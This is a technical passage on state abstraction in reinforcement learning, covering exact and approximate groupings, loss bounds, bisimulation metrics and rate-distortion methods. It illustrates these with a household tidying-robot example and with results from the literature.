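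If the controllers may change their rules from step to step, the merged model gives the exact expected score for any objective that depends only on the record of observations and actions. For rewards that depend on the hidden state, Nixon proves only an approximate bound, and describes it as vacuous for the Tiger problem. In this standard test, an agent can listen, for a reward of −1, or open one of two doors, for a reward of 10, or −100 if the tiger is behind it. The reward depends on the tiger's location, which the observations don't determine.

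Someone who judges a room by whether it looks tidy is a limited observer in this sense. In Case B, this person could eventually discover that there are two kinds of tidy room, because one kind becomes untidy sooner. In Case A, both kinds stay tidy equally long, so the person would have to look under the bed to tell them apart.

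## Weaker conditions that hold for one reward only

When only one reward matters, the partition often doesn't need to be stable, because the forecasts for other rewards are irrelevant. Several weaker conditions use this to allow smaller coarse models, but a condition that holds for one reward may fail if the reward changes.

### Five kinds of grouping

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts known state abstractions into five kinds, according to what the states in a block have in common. The table lists them from strictest to loosest. Q* stands for the Q-values of an optimal policy, and s and t are any two states in the same block.

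| What the grouping preserves | Condition on s and t | Does planning in the coarse model find an optimal fine policy? | Does Q-learning on the blocks find one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each block, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| All Q-values | Q^π(s, a) = Q^π(t, a) for every policy π and action a | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal Q-values | Q*(s, a) = Q*(t, a) for every action a | Yes | Yes |
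| The best action and its value | One action is best in every state of the block, and its Q* is the same in all of them | Yes | Yes, but the estimates may never settle unless the robot explores by a fixed policy |
| The best action | One action is best in every state of the block | Not always | Not always |

Preserving the model is the same condition as bisimulation. In the next row, "every policy" must mean every policy that treats the states of a block alike. Without this restriction, even a stable partition could fail the condition, because s and t may lead to different states of the same block, and a policy could act well in one and badly in the other.

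Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that, after each step, moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Here the robot keeps one estimate for each block and action, so experience from all the states in a block updates the same estimate. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the answers in the last two columns from the earlier work. Learning can be unsteady in the fourth row because an inferior action may be worth different amounts in different states of a block. Its estimate then drifts with the mix of states the robot visits, though it stays below the estimate for the best action.

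### Why the best action is not enough

Merging two states can be unsafe even if an agent can behave optimally without telling them apart. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example with no discounting. An agent starts in one of two equivalent states and chooses between two actions, solid and dashed. Solid gives no reward and leads to a rich state, where either action gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Dashed gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor state, where solid gives 0, dashed gives 1, and either action ends the episode.

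The best plan is to take solid and then dashed, for a total reward of 3. Dashed is a best action in both the rich and the poor state, so a grouping by best action may merge the two states. After the merge, both first actions seem to lead to the same state, and dashed gives 1 more immediate reward. The agent therefore chooses dashed first and gets a total of 2. The merged model can represent the best plan, but neither planning nor learning in it will find that plan.

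In this example the merged states have different rewards, which can't happen under a lifted reward. Case B shows that the problem can still occur with a lifted reward. The robot's actions make no difference in a tidy room, so Put away and Hidden share a best action, and the person's two blocks pass the weakest test. But the optimal values of Put away and Hidden differ (8.59 and 7.57), and the coarse plan is wrong.

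Jong and Stone keep such groupings but restrict where the learner uses them. In their taxi problem, which has 500 states, the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. They give the learner an extra action that drives for a stretch while ignoring the destination, and leave all the ordinary actions available. If ignoring the destination reduces the reward somewhere, the learner can stop choosing the extra action there.

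### Why sharing the value is enough

Suppose now that the states in each block share both a best action and its value. Write v(x) for the shared value in block x, and w(s) for the within-block weights, all of them above zero. If we use v as a guess in the coarse model, the Q-value of action a in block x is

Σ w(s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(φ(s′))] = Σ w(s) Q*(s, a),

where the outer sum runs over the states s in x and the inner one over all next states s′. The two sides are equal because v(φ(s′)) is the true optimal value of s′.

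The shared best action is worth v(x) in every state of the block, so its average value is v(x). No other action can have a higher average. The guess v therefore satisfies the Bellman equation for optimal values in the coarse model. That equation has only one solution, so v is the coarse model's optimal value function. Any action whose average value is v(x) must be optimal in every state of the block, so any optimal coarse plan is also optimal in the fine model.

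This gives a test for plan preservation that is easier to pass than stability. The states in each of the person's blocks only need to share an optimal value and a best action under the lifted reward. They can lead to different states, as long as those states have the same value.

### One grouping, two rewards

Every condition after the first row of the table is stated in terms of Q-values, which depend on the reward. By the necessity argument, any grouping that isn't stable gives wrong forecasts for some reward defined on its own blocks. Changing the reward can also ruin the plan, as a variant of Case A shows.

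Suppose the person now distinguishes three conditions: Tidy, Chair (clothes over a chair) and Doorway (clothes across the doorway). Tidy still contains Put away and Hidden, and each lasts from one step to the next with probability 0.9. When the room becomes untidy, it moves from Put away to Chair or from Hidden to Doorway. In either untidy condition, the robot can put the clothes away, which works half the time and otherwise changes nothing, or hide them, which always works.

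The partition isn't stable, because Put away leads to Chair with probability 0.1 and Hidden never does. This makes no difference under a first reward of 1 for Tidy and 0 for the other two. Chair and Doorway offer the same choices and have the same optimal value, so Put away and Hidden also have equal optimal values, and the coarse model yields the right plan, which is to hide things.

Then somebody trips, and the person changes the reward for Doorway to −10 a step, with everything else unchanged. The forecasts below weight the two tidy states equally and start with the clothes on the chair.

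| Policy | First reward, coarse forecast | First reward, fine model | Second reward, coarse forecast | Second reward, fine model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 8.26 | 8.26 | 4.54 | 0.83 |
| Always put away | 7.03 | 7.03 | 1.28 | 7.03 |

The coarse model still recommends hiding things, which is now worth 0.83, while putting them away is worth 7.03. Other weights change the forecasts but not the recommendation. In the coarse model, a tidy room sometimes leads to the doorway regardless of what the robot did earlier, so the fastest way of tidying looks best. If the robot followed its plan under the first reward, the person could check the model against experience for years and find every prediction about reward correct.

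This grouping preserves the optimal Q-values for the first reward, but not the Q-values of every policy. If the robot puts things away from the chair and hides them from the doorway, Put away is worth 8.59 and Hidden 9.17 under the first reward. Someone using the grouping to evaluate a different policy could therefore get a wrong answer even with the same reward.

### Extreme state aggregation

In the doorway example, as in Case B, the sequence of coarse states isn't Markov, because whether a tidy room will lapse into Chair or Doorway depends on how the robot tidied it. The coarse model averages over the two possibilities and treats the result as an MDP. Planning in this fictitious MDP still gives the right answer for the first reward.

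Hutter (2014) extended this idea to environments that don't have to be MDPs, calling it extreme state aggregation. His fine states are complete histories of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. His main assumption is that any two histories in the same block have equal, or nearly equal, optimal Q-values for every action. A coarse MDP built by averaging within the blocks then has an optimal policy that is also optimal, or nearly so, in the real environment. When the Q-values are exactly equal, the calculation above proves this if we read s as a history, because it doesn't assume that the blocks follow a Markov process.

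Weaker conditions can greatly reduce the number of blocks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, every Q-value lies between 0 and 10. We can divide this range into ten intervals of width 1 and group histories if, for each action, their optimal Q-values fall in the same interval. With two actions, there are at most 10 × 10 = 100 blocks, however complicated the environment is. Narrower intervals give more accurate plans but more blocks, though the maximum still depends only on the width, the discount factor and the number of actions. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) also points out that coarse models can be much smaller if they don't have to be Markov, and that smaller models roughly mean faster planning and learning.

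The blocks are hard to find because sorting histories by their optimal Q-values requires knowing those values, which amounts to having already solved the problem. The result also applies to blocks chosen in advance only if they happen to satisfy its premise. And because the blocks depend on the reward, those that work for one reward may be useless for another.

### Carrying a grouping to a new task

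If finding a grouping requires solving the problem first, the grouping is useful only when it helps with other problems. In the procedure Walsh and colleagues propose for this, the designer solves a sample of source tasks, groups the states of each, and works out which state features each grouping needs. For the new task, the designer keeps every feature that at least one source task needs and drops the rest. They state that, with enough source tasks, the guarantees in the table carry over to the new task, but they omit the proofs for lack of space.

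Their example is a grid in which the state also contains a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. One action raises the counter for a penalty of 1, and another raises the colour for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour. Neither is worth taking. A grouping by optimal Q-values drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the value of raising the colour depends on the current colour. A grouping by best action and value keeps only the two grid coordinates. A grouping by best action alone keeps just one coordinate, and planning with it in the new task gives a poor policy.

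Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the selected features may be insufficient if there are few source tasks or the new task is rare. A person's change of mind can produce such a task. If all the source tasks had used the first doorway reward, the procedure could have dropped the distinction between the wardrobe and the space under the bed, since no source task needed it.

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo posted *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* in April 2026, but it describes research that ended in June 2021. They define the transfer value of a grouping by the best fine policy that treats each block uniformly. They prove that if one grouping has strictly higher transfer value than another, it must separate some pair of states that the other merges. For two tasks, they also define the transfer cover, the set of fine states in the new task whose coarse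 state also occurs in the old task. A policy learned on the old task specifies actions only for those states.

These definitions help show what a grouping makes possible, but they don't reveal the failure in the doorway example. The new reward doesn't remove any states, so the cover is complete. The transfer value is also at its maximum under both rewards, because a policy on the person's three conditions can match the best fine policy. Under the second reward, that policy puts things away from the chair and hides them from the doorway, but a person who plans in the coarse model won't choose it, as in Case B.

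Vereecken and colleagues also propose reducing the dependence on a single reward by grouping states according to predictions of outcomes, which are features of the environment that matter for reward but don't belong to any one task. They prove that such groupings allow optimal transfer between tasks in which a fixed sequence of actions does as well as reacting to the current state. That is a severe restriction for a household robot, which often has to check whether it has picked something up before deciding what to do next.

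### Homomorphic Markov chains

A different way to relax the conditions is to ask only that the coarse model be right on average. In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao and colleagues fix a policy and write P_S for the transition matrix of the resulting Markov chain. Their coarse states form a set U and have a transition matrix P_U. A third matrix, P_ν, has one row for each coarse state, and the row spreads that coarse state over the fine states, much as within-block weights do. The coarse chain is homomorphic to the fine one if

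P_U P_ν = P_ν P_S

and the coarse rewards are the averages P_ν R_S. On the left, we take a step in the coarse chain and then spread the result over the fine states. On the right, we spread first and then take a step in the fine chain. The condition says that both routes give the same distribution over fine states.

The coarse values are therefore averages of the fine ones, V_U = P_ν V_S. Applying the condition t times gives P_U^t P_ν = P_ν P_S^t, so the expected reward t steps ahead is the same in both chains, and so are the discounted sums.

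For a single policy, this condition can hold where stability fails. In Case B, if the robot always hides things and the coarse state Tidy stands entirely for Hidden, the condition holds and the coarse chain correctly gives 6.21 for an untidy room. If the robot always puts things away and Tidy stands entirely for Put away, the coarse chain correctly gives 7.03. But averages are less informative than forecasts for each state. For the robot that always hides things, the coarse value of Tidy is 6.90, which is wrong for a room where the clothes start in the wardrobe, whose correct value is 8.20.

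We can compare policies in one coarse model only if the same P_ν works for all of them. Zhao and colleagues require this in their definition of a homomorphic mapping, a condition they describe as strictly weaker than an MDP homomorphism. In their example, every action leads to one of two distributions over next states or to a mixture of the two. Two coarse states are then enough to meet their condition, while a homomorphism may need at least three.

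Case A is an example of the opposite. Its two blocks are stable, so under the lifted reward it has a homomorphism onto two states. Hiding things leads to Hidden and putting them away leads to Put away, however, so the two policies again need different weights for Tidy. More unusual choices of P_ν don't help either:

1. List the fine states in the order Put away, Hidden, Untidy. Any mixture of the two tidy states has a 0.1 chance of becoming untidy at the next step, so some row of P_ν must give weight to Untidy.
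2. When the robot switches from putting away to hiding, that row's next distribution changes by a multiple of (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The condition holds for both policies, so this vector must be a combination of the rows of P_ν.
3. One more step with hiding turns it into (−0.45, 0.4, 0.05), which must also be a combination of the rows.
4. These two vectors each add up to zero and aren't multiples of each other. Together with any row of P_ν, which adds up to 1, they span all three dimensions. P_ν therefore needs three rows, and the coarse model is no smaller than the fine one.

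Neither condition is weaker than the other once a single P_ν has to serve every policy. Zhao and colleagues also give a test: a homomorphic mapping exists if and only if the rows of P_ν span every transition distribution in the fine model. The "if" part is sound, but the "only if" part fails for a world with two states and one action that changes nothing. A single coarse state with equal weights satisfies the condition there, although the transition distributions span two dimensions. The test is also hard to pass. If every action is deterministic, each state that some action can reach adds a dimension, so the coarse model can be smaller only by the number of states that no action reaches.

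Unlike the conditions in the lower rows of the table, the condition on transitions doesn't depend on the reward, so a homomorphic mapping remains valid if the reward changes. But the mapping is of little use to a person who thinks in broad situations, because its coarse states are distributions that may overlap, and a fine state need not belong to any particular one. The coarse reward is also an average of fine rewards, so computing it requires already having them.

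### When the person may change the reward

If a grouping with k blocks preserves all Q-values for k linearly independent rewards on the blocks, it preserves them for every reward on the blocks, which makes the partition stable. This is because, for any fixed coarse policy, the difference in value between two states in a block depends linearly on the reward, so a grouping that works for two rewards also works for every weighted sum of them. One of the k rewards can be constant, and a constant reward always works, so only the other k − 1 need to be checked. With only Tidy and Untidy, checking a single reward that distinguishes them is enough, which is why the doorway example needed a third condition.

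The argument doesn't extend to optimal Q-values, because the optimal policy can change with the reward. A grouping that preserves optimal Q-values for several rewards isn't guaranteed to preserve them for a mix of those rewards.

As in Case B, a robot that plans in its own fine model avoids the problem. The choice of grouping matters when the person does the planning, or when a designer has compressed the robot's model to suit the original reward. Under the first doorway reward, the coarsest grouping by optimal Q-values merges Chair with Doorway, and Put away with Hidden. The robot's model then can't represent the person's new reward, which gives different numbers to two conditions that the model has merged.

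A person who expects to revise the reward and wants the coarse model to stay reliable therefore needs a stable partition. In the doorway example, that means splitting Tidy in two, for four blocks instead of three. Where a stable partition is impractical, the designer could list the rewards the person might plausibly adopt and keep every distinction that any of them requires, as Walsh and colleagues do with features. The coarse model then stays reliable for the rewards on the list, but a reward that nobody thought of, such as the one after the fall in the doorway, can still lead to the wrong plan.

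## Approximate conditions and the size of the error

Few useful coarse models are exact, so a person who plans with one needs to know how much its errors can worsen the plan. For a fine state s and an action a, the model's error is the sum, over all blocks, of the absolute difference between the true probability of reaching the block and the coarse model's probability. The largest such error for any s and a is called ε. It is zero if the partition is stable and the coarse model's probabilities are correct, and it can't exceed 2.

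### A bound for the lifted reward

Fix a coarse policy π̄ and write a for the action it takes in the fine state s. V(s) is what the policy really yields from s, and V̄(φ(s)) is the forecast. Both Bellman equations contain the same reward, R̄(φ(s)), which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

V(s) − V̄(φ(s)) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − V̄(φ(s′))] + γ Σ [P(y | s, a) − P̄(y | φ(s), a)] V̄(y),

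with the first sum over fine states s′ and the second over blocks y. The first sum passes on the forecast errors of the next states, and the second is the new error made at this step.

Let Δ be the largest forecast error in any state. The first term is then at most γΔ. In the second term, the brackets add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. At most ε/2 of probability is therefore in the wrong place, and the worst that can happen is that it sits on the best block when it belongs on the worst. This costs ε/2 times span(V̄), the gap between the highest and lowest coarse values. So Δ ≤ γΔ + γ·ε·span(V̄)/2, which gives

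Δ ≤ γ·ε·span(V̄) / (2(1 − γ)).

The same bound holds between the optimal values of the two models, since taking the maximum over actions can't enlarge the largest difference. The optimal coarse value is therefore within this bound of both the optimal fine value and the value that the coarse plan achieves in the fine model, so the coarse plan loses at most twice the bound, or γ·ε·span(V̄)/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same factor of two for a pair of models with the same states.

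In Case B, where hidden mess comes back sooner than the person thinks, Hidden is the only state with an error. It stays tidy with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9 and becomes untidy with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, so ε is 0.8. The optimal coarse values are 9.17 and 8.26, a span of 0.92. The forecasts can be wrong by at most 3.3, and the largest actual error is about 2.3. The bound on the plan's loss is about 6.6, and the actual loss is 0.82.

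The loss bound is much looser because it allows for the coarse model both overrating the chosen plan and underrating a better one. Starting from an untidy room, the coarse model overrates hiding by 2.05 but values putting things away correctly. It values hiding 1.23 above putting things away, so hiding is actually worse by 2.05 − 1.23 = 0.82.

Published bounds usually replace the span with its largest possible value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, coarse values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the loss bound becomes γ·ε/(1 − γ)². In Case B this bound is 72, although values cannot exceed 10. Using the actual span gives a better bound and requires no extra computation, because planning in the coarse model already produces the coarse values. Finding ε is harder because it requires the fine model.

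"Loss" here means loss of lifted reward. In Case A, ε is zero, so the bound correctly gives zero loss for the coarse plan, even though that plan leaves the person almost 32 worse off. The published bounds have the same limitation when applied to a lifted reward.

### Why small errors sometimes matter a great deal

If we repeatedly substitute the error equation into itself, we find that a forecast's error is exactly the discounted sum of the new errors at each step, over the states the robot really visits. In Case B, each step in Hidden makes the forecast too high by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.33. A robot that always hides things, starting from an untidy room, spends 6.21 discounted steps in Hidden. Multiplying the two gives 2.05, the gap between the forecast of 8.26 and the true value of 6.21. A robot that always puts things away never enters Hidden, so its forecast is exact even though ε is 0.8.

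This also explains why the cruder bound has two factors of 1/(1 − γ). One comes from the number of steps on which errors can occur, and the other from the loss caused by a single error whose consequences last forever.

Lobel and Parr give an example in which both factors matter. In the first model, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives 0, and the agent can't leave either. The second model is identical except that the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the good state is worth 100 in the first model and about 50 in the second. An error of one percentage point in the transition probability roughly halves the value because the agent can never return to the good state.

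A tidy room is different because the robot can tidy it again when it becomes untidy. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the largest possible value from 10 to 100, but the difference in value between Tidy and Untidy in the person's model stays at about 0.91. Errors still occur on more steps, but each is no larger than before. A household robot can therefore use rough estimates of how long a shelf stays neat, but it needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to drop a vase.

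The standard result on forecast errors, the simulation lemma, also overestimates how errors accumulate. As Lobel and Parr point out, its proof lets another ε/2 of the probability go astray at every step, even after the total would exceed 1. They track what the two forecasts still have in common, which is at least (1 − ε/2)^t after t steps. When the rewards agree and lie between 0 and 1, the error in the values is at most

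1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

and the leaking state shows that no smaller bound holds in general. Their models must have the same states, but we can turn a coarse model into one with fine states by dividing each block's probability among its members in the proportions of the fine model. For forecasts in Case B, their bound is 7.8 and the simulation lemma's is 36. The span gives 3.3, because it uses the fact that the room can recover.

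*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that when planning with a learned model goes badly, the error at a single step is a likelier cause than the compounding errors practitioners often blame, and that the usual training losses don't make this single-step error small in the sense the theory requires. The forecast for hiding in Case B fails in this way. The person's estimate for Hidden is wrong by 0.4 from the start, and a long horizon only adds up the results.

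### Approximate homomorphisms

The bound with (1 − γ)² is a special case of an older result that also allows for renamed actions and errors in the reward. *Approximate Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2004) keeps a homomorphism's state and action maps but does not require merged state-action pairs to behave identically. The coarse model uses a weighted average of the merged pairs' rewards and block probabilities.

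Let K_r be the largest difference between a fine reward and its coarse average, K_p the largest total difference in block probabilities, and δ the range of the coarse rewards. The optimal coarse plan then loses at most

2/(1 − γ) × [K_r + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × K_p/2].

With a lifted reward, K_r is zero and K_p is ε, so this bound reduces to the cruder one when rewards range from 0 to 1. The proof uses results by Whitt (1978) and resembles the derivation above. It lifts the optimal coarse values, applies one fine update, and measures how far the values move.

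In the symmetric grid from earlier, suppose that moving east from square A succeeds with probability 0.9 and moving north from its mirror image B succeeds with probability 0.8. If the merged model uses the average, 0.85, it is off by 0.05 for success and 0.05 for failure, and K_p is the sum, 0.1. If γ is 0.9, rewards range from 0 to 1 and all the merged rewards agree, the bound on the loss is 9, when the largest possible loss is 10. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, although Ravindran and Barto note that slight asymmetries of this sort don't significantly affect the best route to the goal.

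Averaging can also produce a coarse model that describes none of the fine states. In another of their examples, an agent crosses a space made up of four roughly symmetric quarters, which the coarse model merges. One square is open in three of the quarters and blocked in the fourth, so the coarse model gives a move into that square a 75% chance of success, although in the fine model the move either always succeeds or always fails, depending on the quarter. If a blocked move leaves the agent where it was, K_p is 1.5.

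Ravindran and Barto concede that their definition is very inclusive, since there is an approximate homomorphism from any MDP to any other. Only the size of the bound distinguishes the useful homomorphisms from the useless ones. Even when the bound is huge, the plan may lose nothing, because it depends only on which action has the highest value in each state. With γ = 1, the error can be unbounded.

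### Similar models and similar Q-values

It is also possible to bound the loss by comparing merged states with each other rather than with the coarse model. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, by Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, does this for four kinds of grouping, with rewards between 0 and 1 and any within-block weights. The most basic puts two states together only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most some tolerance, here called q, for every action. The coarse plan then loses at most

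2q/(1 − γ)².

The proof first bounds the error in the coarse Q-values. Averaging Q-values that differ by at most q adds an error of at most q at each step, and with discounting these errors sum to at most q/(1 − γ). The action that looks best in the coarse model is therefore at most 2q/(1 − γ) worse than the best action. A robot can make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ) and gives 2q/(1 − γ)².

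When states are grouped by similar models, their rewards and their probabilities of reaching each block may differ by at most m. With n fine states, the loss is at most 2m(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³. The other two kinds of grouping use the relative sizes of a state's Q-values, either directly or after exponentiating them, so they can merge states whose Q-values have similar ratios but different magnitudes.

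| Bound on the loss in Case B (actual loss 0.82) | Person's model, Tidy lasts with probability 0.9 | Equal weights, Tidy lasts with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Span of the coarse values | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Approximate homomorphism | 72 | 36 |
| Similar optimal Q-values | 205 | 205 |
| Similar models | 2,240 | 2,240 |

Equal weights put the coarse model halfway between the two kinds of tidy room, which halves ε and slightly reduces the span. This improves the guarantee, but the plan is still to hide things, so the loss is the same. The last bound is large partly because it grows with the number of fine states. The approximate-homomorphism bound uses the total difference over all blocks and is smaller under the same assumptions.

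Hutter's extreme state aggregation has the same guarantee as grouping states by similar Q-values. With γ = 0.9, the intervals of width 1 described earlier allow a loss of up to 200, although the Q-values span a range of only 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires intervals of width 0.005, which means 2,000 intervals per action and, with two actions, up to 4 million blocks. This number doesn't depend on the size of the environment, but it is far more than the few situations a person has in mind.

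Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman tested grouping states by Q-values on five small problems with γ = 0.95. They solved each problem, then went through its states in random order and merged those whose optimal Q-values were close enough, weighting merged states equally. The largest possible value at this discount is 20, and the bound is below 20 only when q is below 0.025.

In NChain, a row of ten states with a large reward at the far end, they could merge states without loss as the tolerance rose from zero. Merging caused almost no loss in Minefield, a grid with randomly placed mines, where they set the tolerance q to 0.5, which gives a bound of 400. Upworld, a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide in which the agent should always go up, shrinks to one block per row without loss even at zero tolerance.

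The results for Taxi and a randomly generated problem with 100 states show how the structure of a task affects the loss. There was no loss on Taxi with q between 0.02 and 0.025, and then performance fell sharply. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman attribute this to Taxi's single goal, since an agent gets no reward if it can't distinguish the states it must tell apart to reach that goal. The random problem has many near-optimal policies, so performance on it declined gradually. These experiments started from a full solution of the fine problem, so they show how much compression is possible but not how to find it.

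### Bisimulation metrics

Adding up differences in probability treats every misplaced outcome alike, though it matters little if a robot ends up in one of two nearly equivalent states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) dealt with this by defining a distance between states that depends on the distances between the states that come next. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, restate the definition as

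d(s, t) = max over a of { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) }.

W_d is the Wasserstein, or Kantorovich, distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the first distribution into the second, where the distance from state s′ to state t′ is d(s′, t′). The definition is circular, but for γ below 1 it has exactly one solution, the fixed point of the right-hand side. We can find it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

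In Case B with the lifted reward, Put away leads to itself with probability 0.9 and to Untidy with 0.1, while Hidden leads to itself with 0.5 and to Untidy with 0.5. The cheapest rearrangement leaves 0.1 at Untidy, moves 0.5 from Put away to Hidden and moves 0.4 from Put away to Untidy. The rewards are equal, so

d(Put away, Hidden) = 0.9 × [0.5 × d(Put away, Hidden) + 0.4 × d(Put away, Untidy)].

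Solving this together with the equations for the other two pairs gives the distances below.

| Pair | Distance | Difference in optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Put away and Hidden | 1.62 | 1.02 |
| Hidden and Untidy | 1.82 | 0.54 |
| Put away and Untidy | 2.48 | 1.56 |

Two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and their optimal values never differ by more than their distance. But the distance allows for the worst action at every step, so it can rank pairs differently from the optimal values. Put away and Hidden are the best pair to merge by distance, and the person does merge them. Hidden and Untidy are the best pair by optimal value, and with equal weights merging them gives the right plan, because hiding things then makes no progress in the coarse model. This merger also combines states with different lifted rewards, which nobody thinking in terms of Tidy and Untidy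 would do.

### Matching actions with different names

The bisimulation metric compares each action with the action of the same name, so it sees no likeness between mirror-image squares where the agent must go in different directions. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, let each action find its best match. Write

c(s, a; t, b) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, b))

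for the difference between action a in s and action b in t. The new distance is

d(s, t) = max { max over a of min over b of c(s, a; t, b), max over b of min over a of c(s, a; t, b) }.

The distance between two states is the largest gap between an action in either state and its best match in the other. It is zero exactly when some homomorphism merges the two states. It also bounds the difference in their optimal values, and this bound is at least as tight as the one from the bisimulation metric because the distance is never larger than that metric. If we replace the Wasserstein distance with the cruder total variation distance, which treats all misplaced outcomes as equally far off, the guarantee for a coarse plan reduces to the one for approximate homomorphisms.

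Taylor and colleagues tested both distances on a cross with four arms of six squares each and a reward of 1 in the centre. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. They grouped states that lay within a given distance of a randomly chosen one. The new metric, which allows actions to be matched, gives a guarantee on values that is only half as strong, so they halved its permitted distance to make the comparison fair. The number of groups still dropped quickly to 6 or 7, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. With the older metric, compressing the cross required a much larger permitted distance, and neighbouring squares tended to merge first, even though they can behave quite differently.

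Computing either distance takes a lot of computation, because every update requires solving a rearrangement problem for every pair of states. Taylor and colleagues suggest that doing so can be worthwhile when plenty of computing power is available beforehand but little afterwards, as with a mobile device.

### Choosing the weights

The bounds so far hold for any within-block weights, or depend on them only through the size of the error. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, shows that good weights can remove a whole factor of 1/(1 − γ). In his setting, the agent stores one value for each block but looks one step ahead in the fine model when it chooses an action. Let e be half the largest spread of optimal values within a block, which is the best accuracy that one number per block can achieve. With arbitrary weights, the loss in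 any state is at most

4γe/(1 − γ)².

This bound is sharp for equal weights. In Van Roy's example, an agent can either stay where it is and incur a cost at every step, or move to a state where it remains forever at no cost. The zero-cost state shares a block with many costly states that the agent visits at most once. With equal weights, the costly states make the whole block appear to have a high cost at every step. If a visit to one of them costs 2 and γ is 0.99, the agent will accept a cost of nearly 396 per step to avoid the zero-cost state.

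The remedy is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run under the resulting policy. The costly states then have almost no weight, and the agent moves to the free state. In general, the loss averaged over the states the agent visits is at most 2γe/(1 − γ). Van Roy shows that this average loss becomes comparable to the maximum loss as γ approaches 1.

The weights and the policy depend on each other. Van Roy warns that consistent weights may not exist, and that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find them if they do. Temporal-difference learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, implicitly weights states by how often it visits them, so it satisfies a similar bound if it converges.

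The costs in Van Roy's example vary within a block, so the example can't occur with a lifted reward, which is constant within each block. In Case B, using consistent weights lowers the bound from 184 to 9.2 but doesn't change the robot's behavior, because no choice of weights changes the coarse plan.

### Bounds without discounting

All these guarantees weaken as γ approaches 1, which is a problem because many tasks have no natural discount factor. For example, a person may want a room to be tidy as much of the time as possible. Without discounting, the equation for the bisimulation metric can have infinitely many solutions.

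Zurek and colleagues replace the equation with a two-player game that starts from a pair of fine states. The challenger picks one of the states and an action there. The matcher picks an action in the other state and chooses how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference between the two rewards, and play continues from the next pair. The distance is the challenger's expected total when both play as well as they can. With discounting, this is the distance with matched actions, or the original metric if the matcher must always answer with the same action. The game still gives a single answer without discounting.

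That answer may be infinite. Zurek and colleagues construct a problem in which every state can be reached from every other, but any two distinct states are infinitely far apart because the challenger can always keep them from meeting. They recover finite distances in many such problems by making the challenger control the same state throughout. In Case B, the original metric stays finite when we remove the discount. The distance between Put away and Hidden rises from 1.62 to 3.67, while every bound with 1 − γ in the denominator becomes infinite.

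They also bound the loss in long-run reward per step. Suppose the undiscounted counterparts of the optimal values and Q-values vary by at most v within each block, and the best long-run reward doesn't depend on the starting state. Then the coarse plan loses at most 16Kv per step, where K is the number of coarse updates needed to halve the difference between any two guesses about the relative values of the blocks. K is small when the effects of a bad step soon fade, as in the tidy room. In Case B, K is 1 and v is 1.33, but the constant 16 makes the bound too large to help. It is about 21 per step, while the reward can't exceed 1 and the actual loss is 0.17.

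### Choosing how much detail to keep

A designer can limit how much information the coarse model keeps instead of setting a tolerance for error. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed for lossy compression, studies the trade-off between the number of bits a code uses and the error it introduces. Abel and others applied it to state abstraction in 2019, using demonstrations by an expert. Rosas (2026) compresses states and actions together in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* and measures the error with distances like those above.

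In this approach a fine state doesn't have to belong to one block. An encoder sends it to coarse states with certain probabilities, and another encoder does the same for actions. The method looks for encoders that minimise

(bits about the state) + λ × (bits about the action) + β × (average distance between a state-action pair and its representative).

The model is coarse when β is small and becomes more detailed as β increases, while λ sets the penalty on information about actions relative to information about states.

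Rosas also proves that the error in the estimated optimal values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error. The learning error measures how far the agent is from having solved the coarse problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the coarse model distorts the fine one. Once the learning error is as small as the abstraction error, further practice in the same coarse model does little to reduce the total, so the agent should move to a finer model. The theorem uses the worst distortion over all states, while the encoders minimise the average, so the bound applies to them only under further conditions.

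In three small test problems, this rule found optimal policies while keeping much less detail than the exact methods. Each figure is the effective number of state-action pairs as a share of the full number.

| Problem | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, navigation through doorways | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| DoorKey, fetching a key to open a door | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

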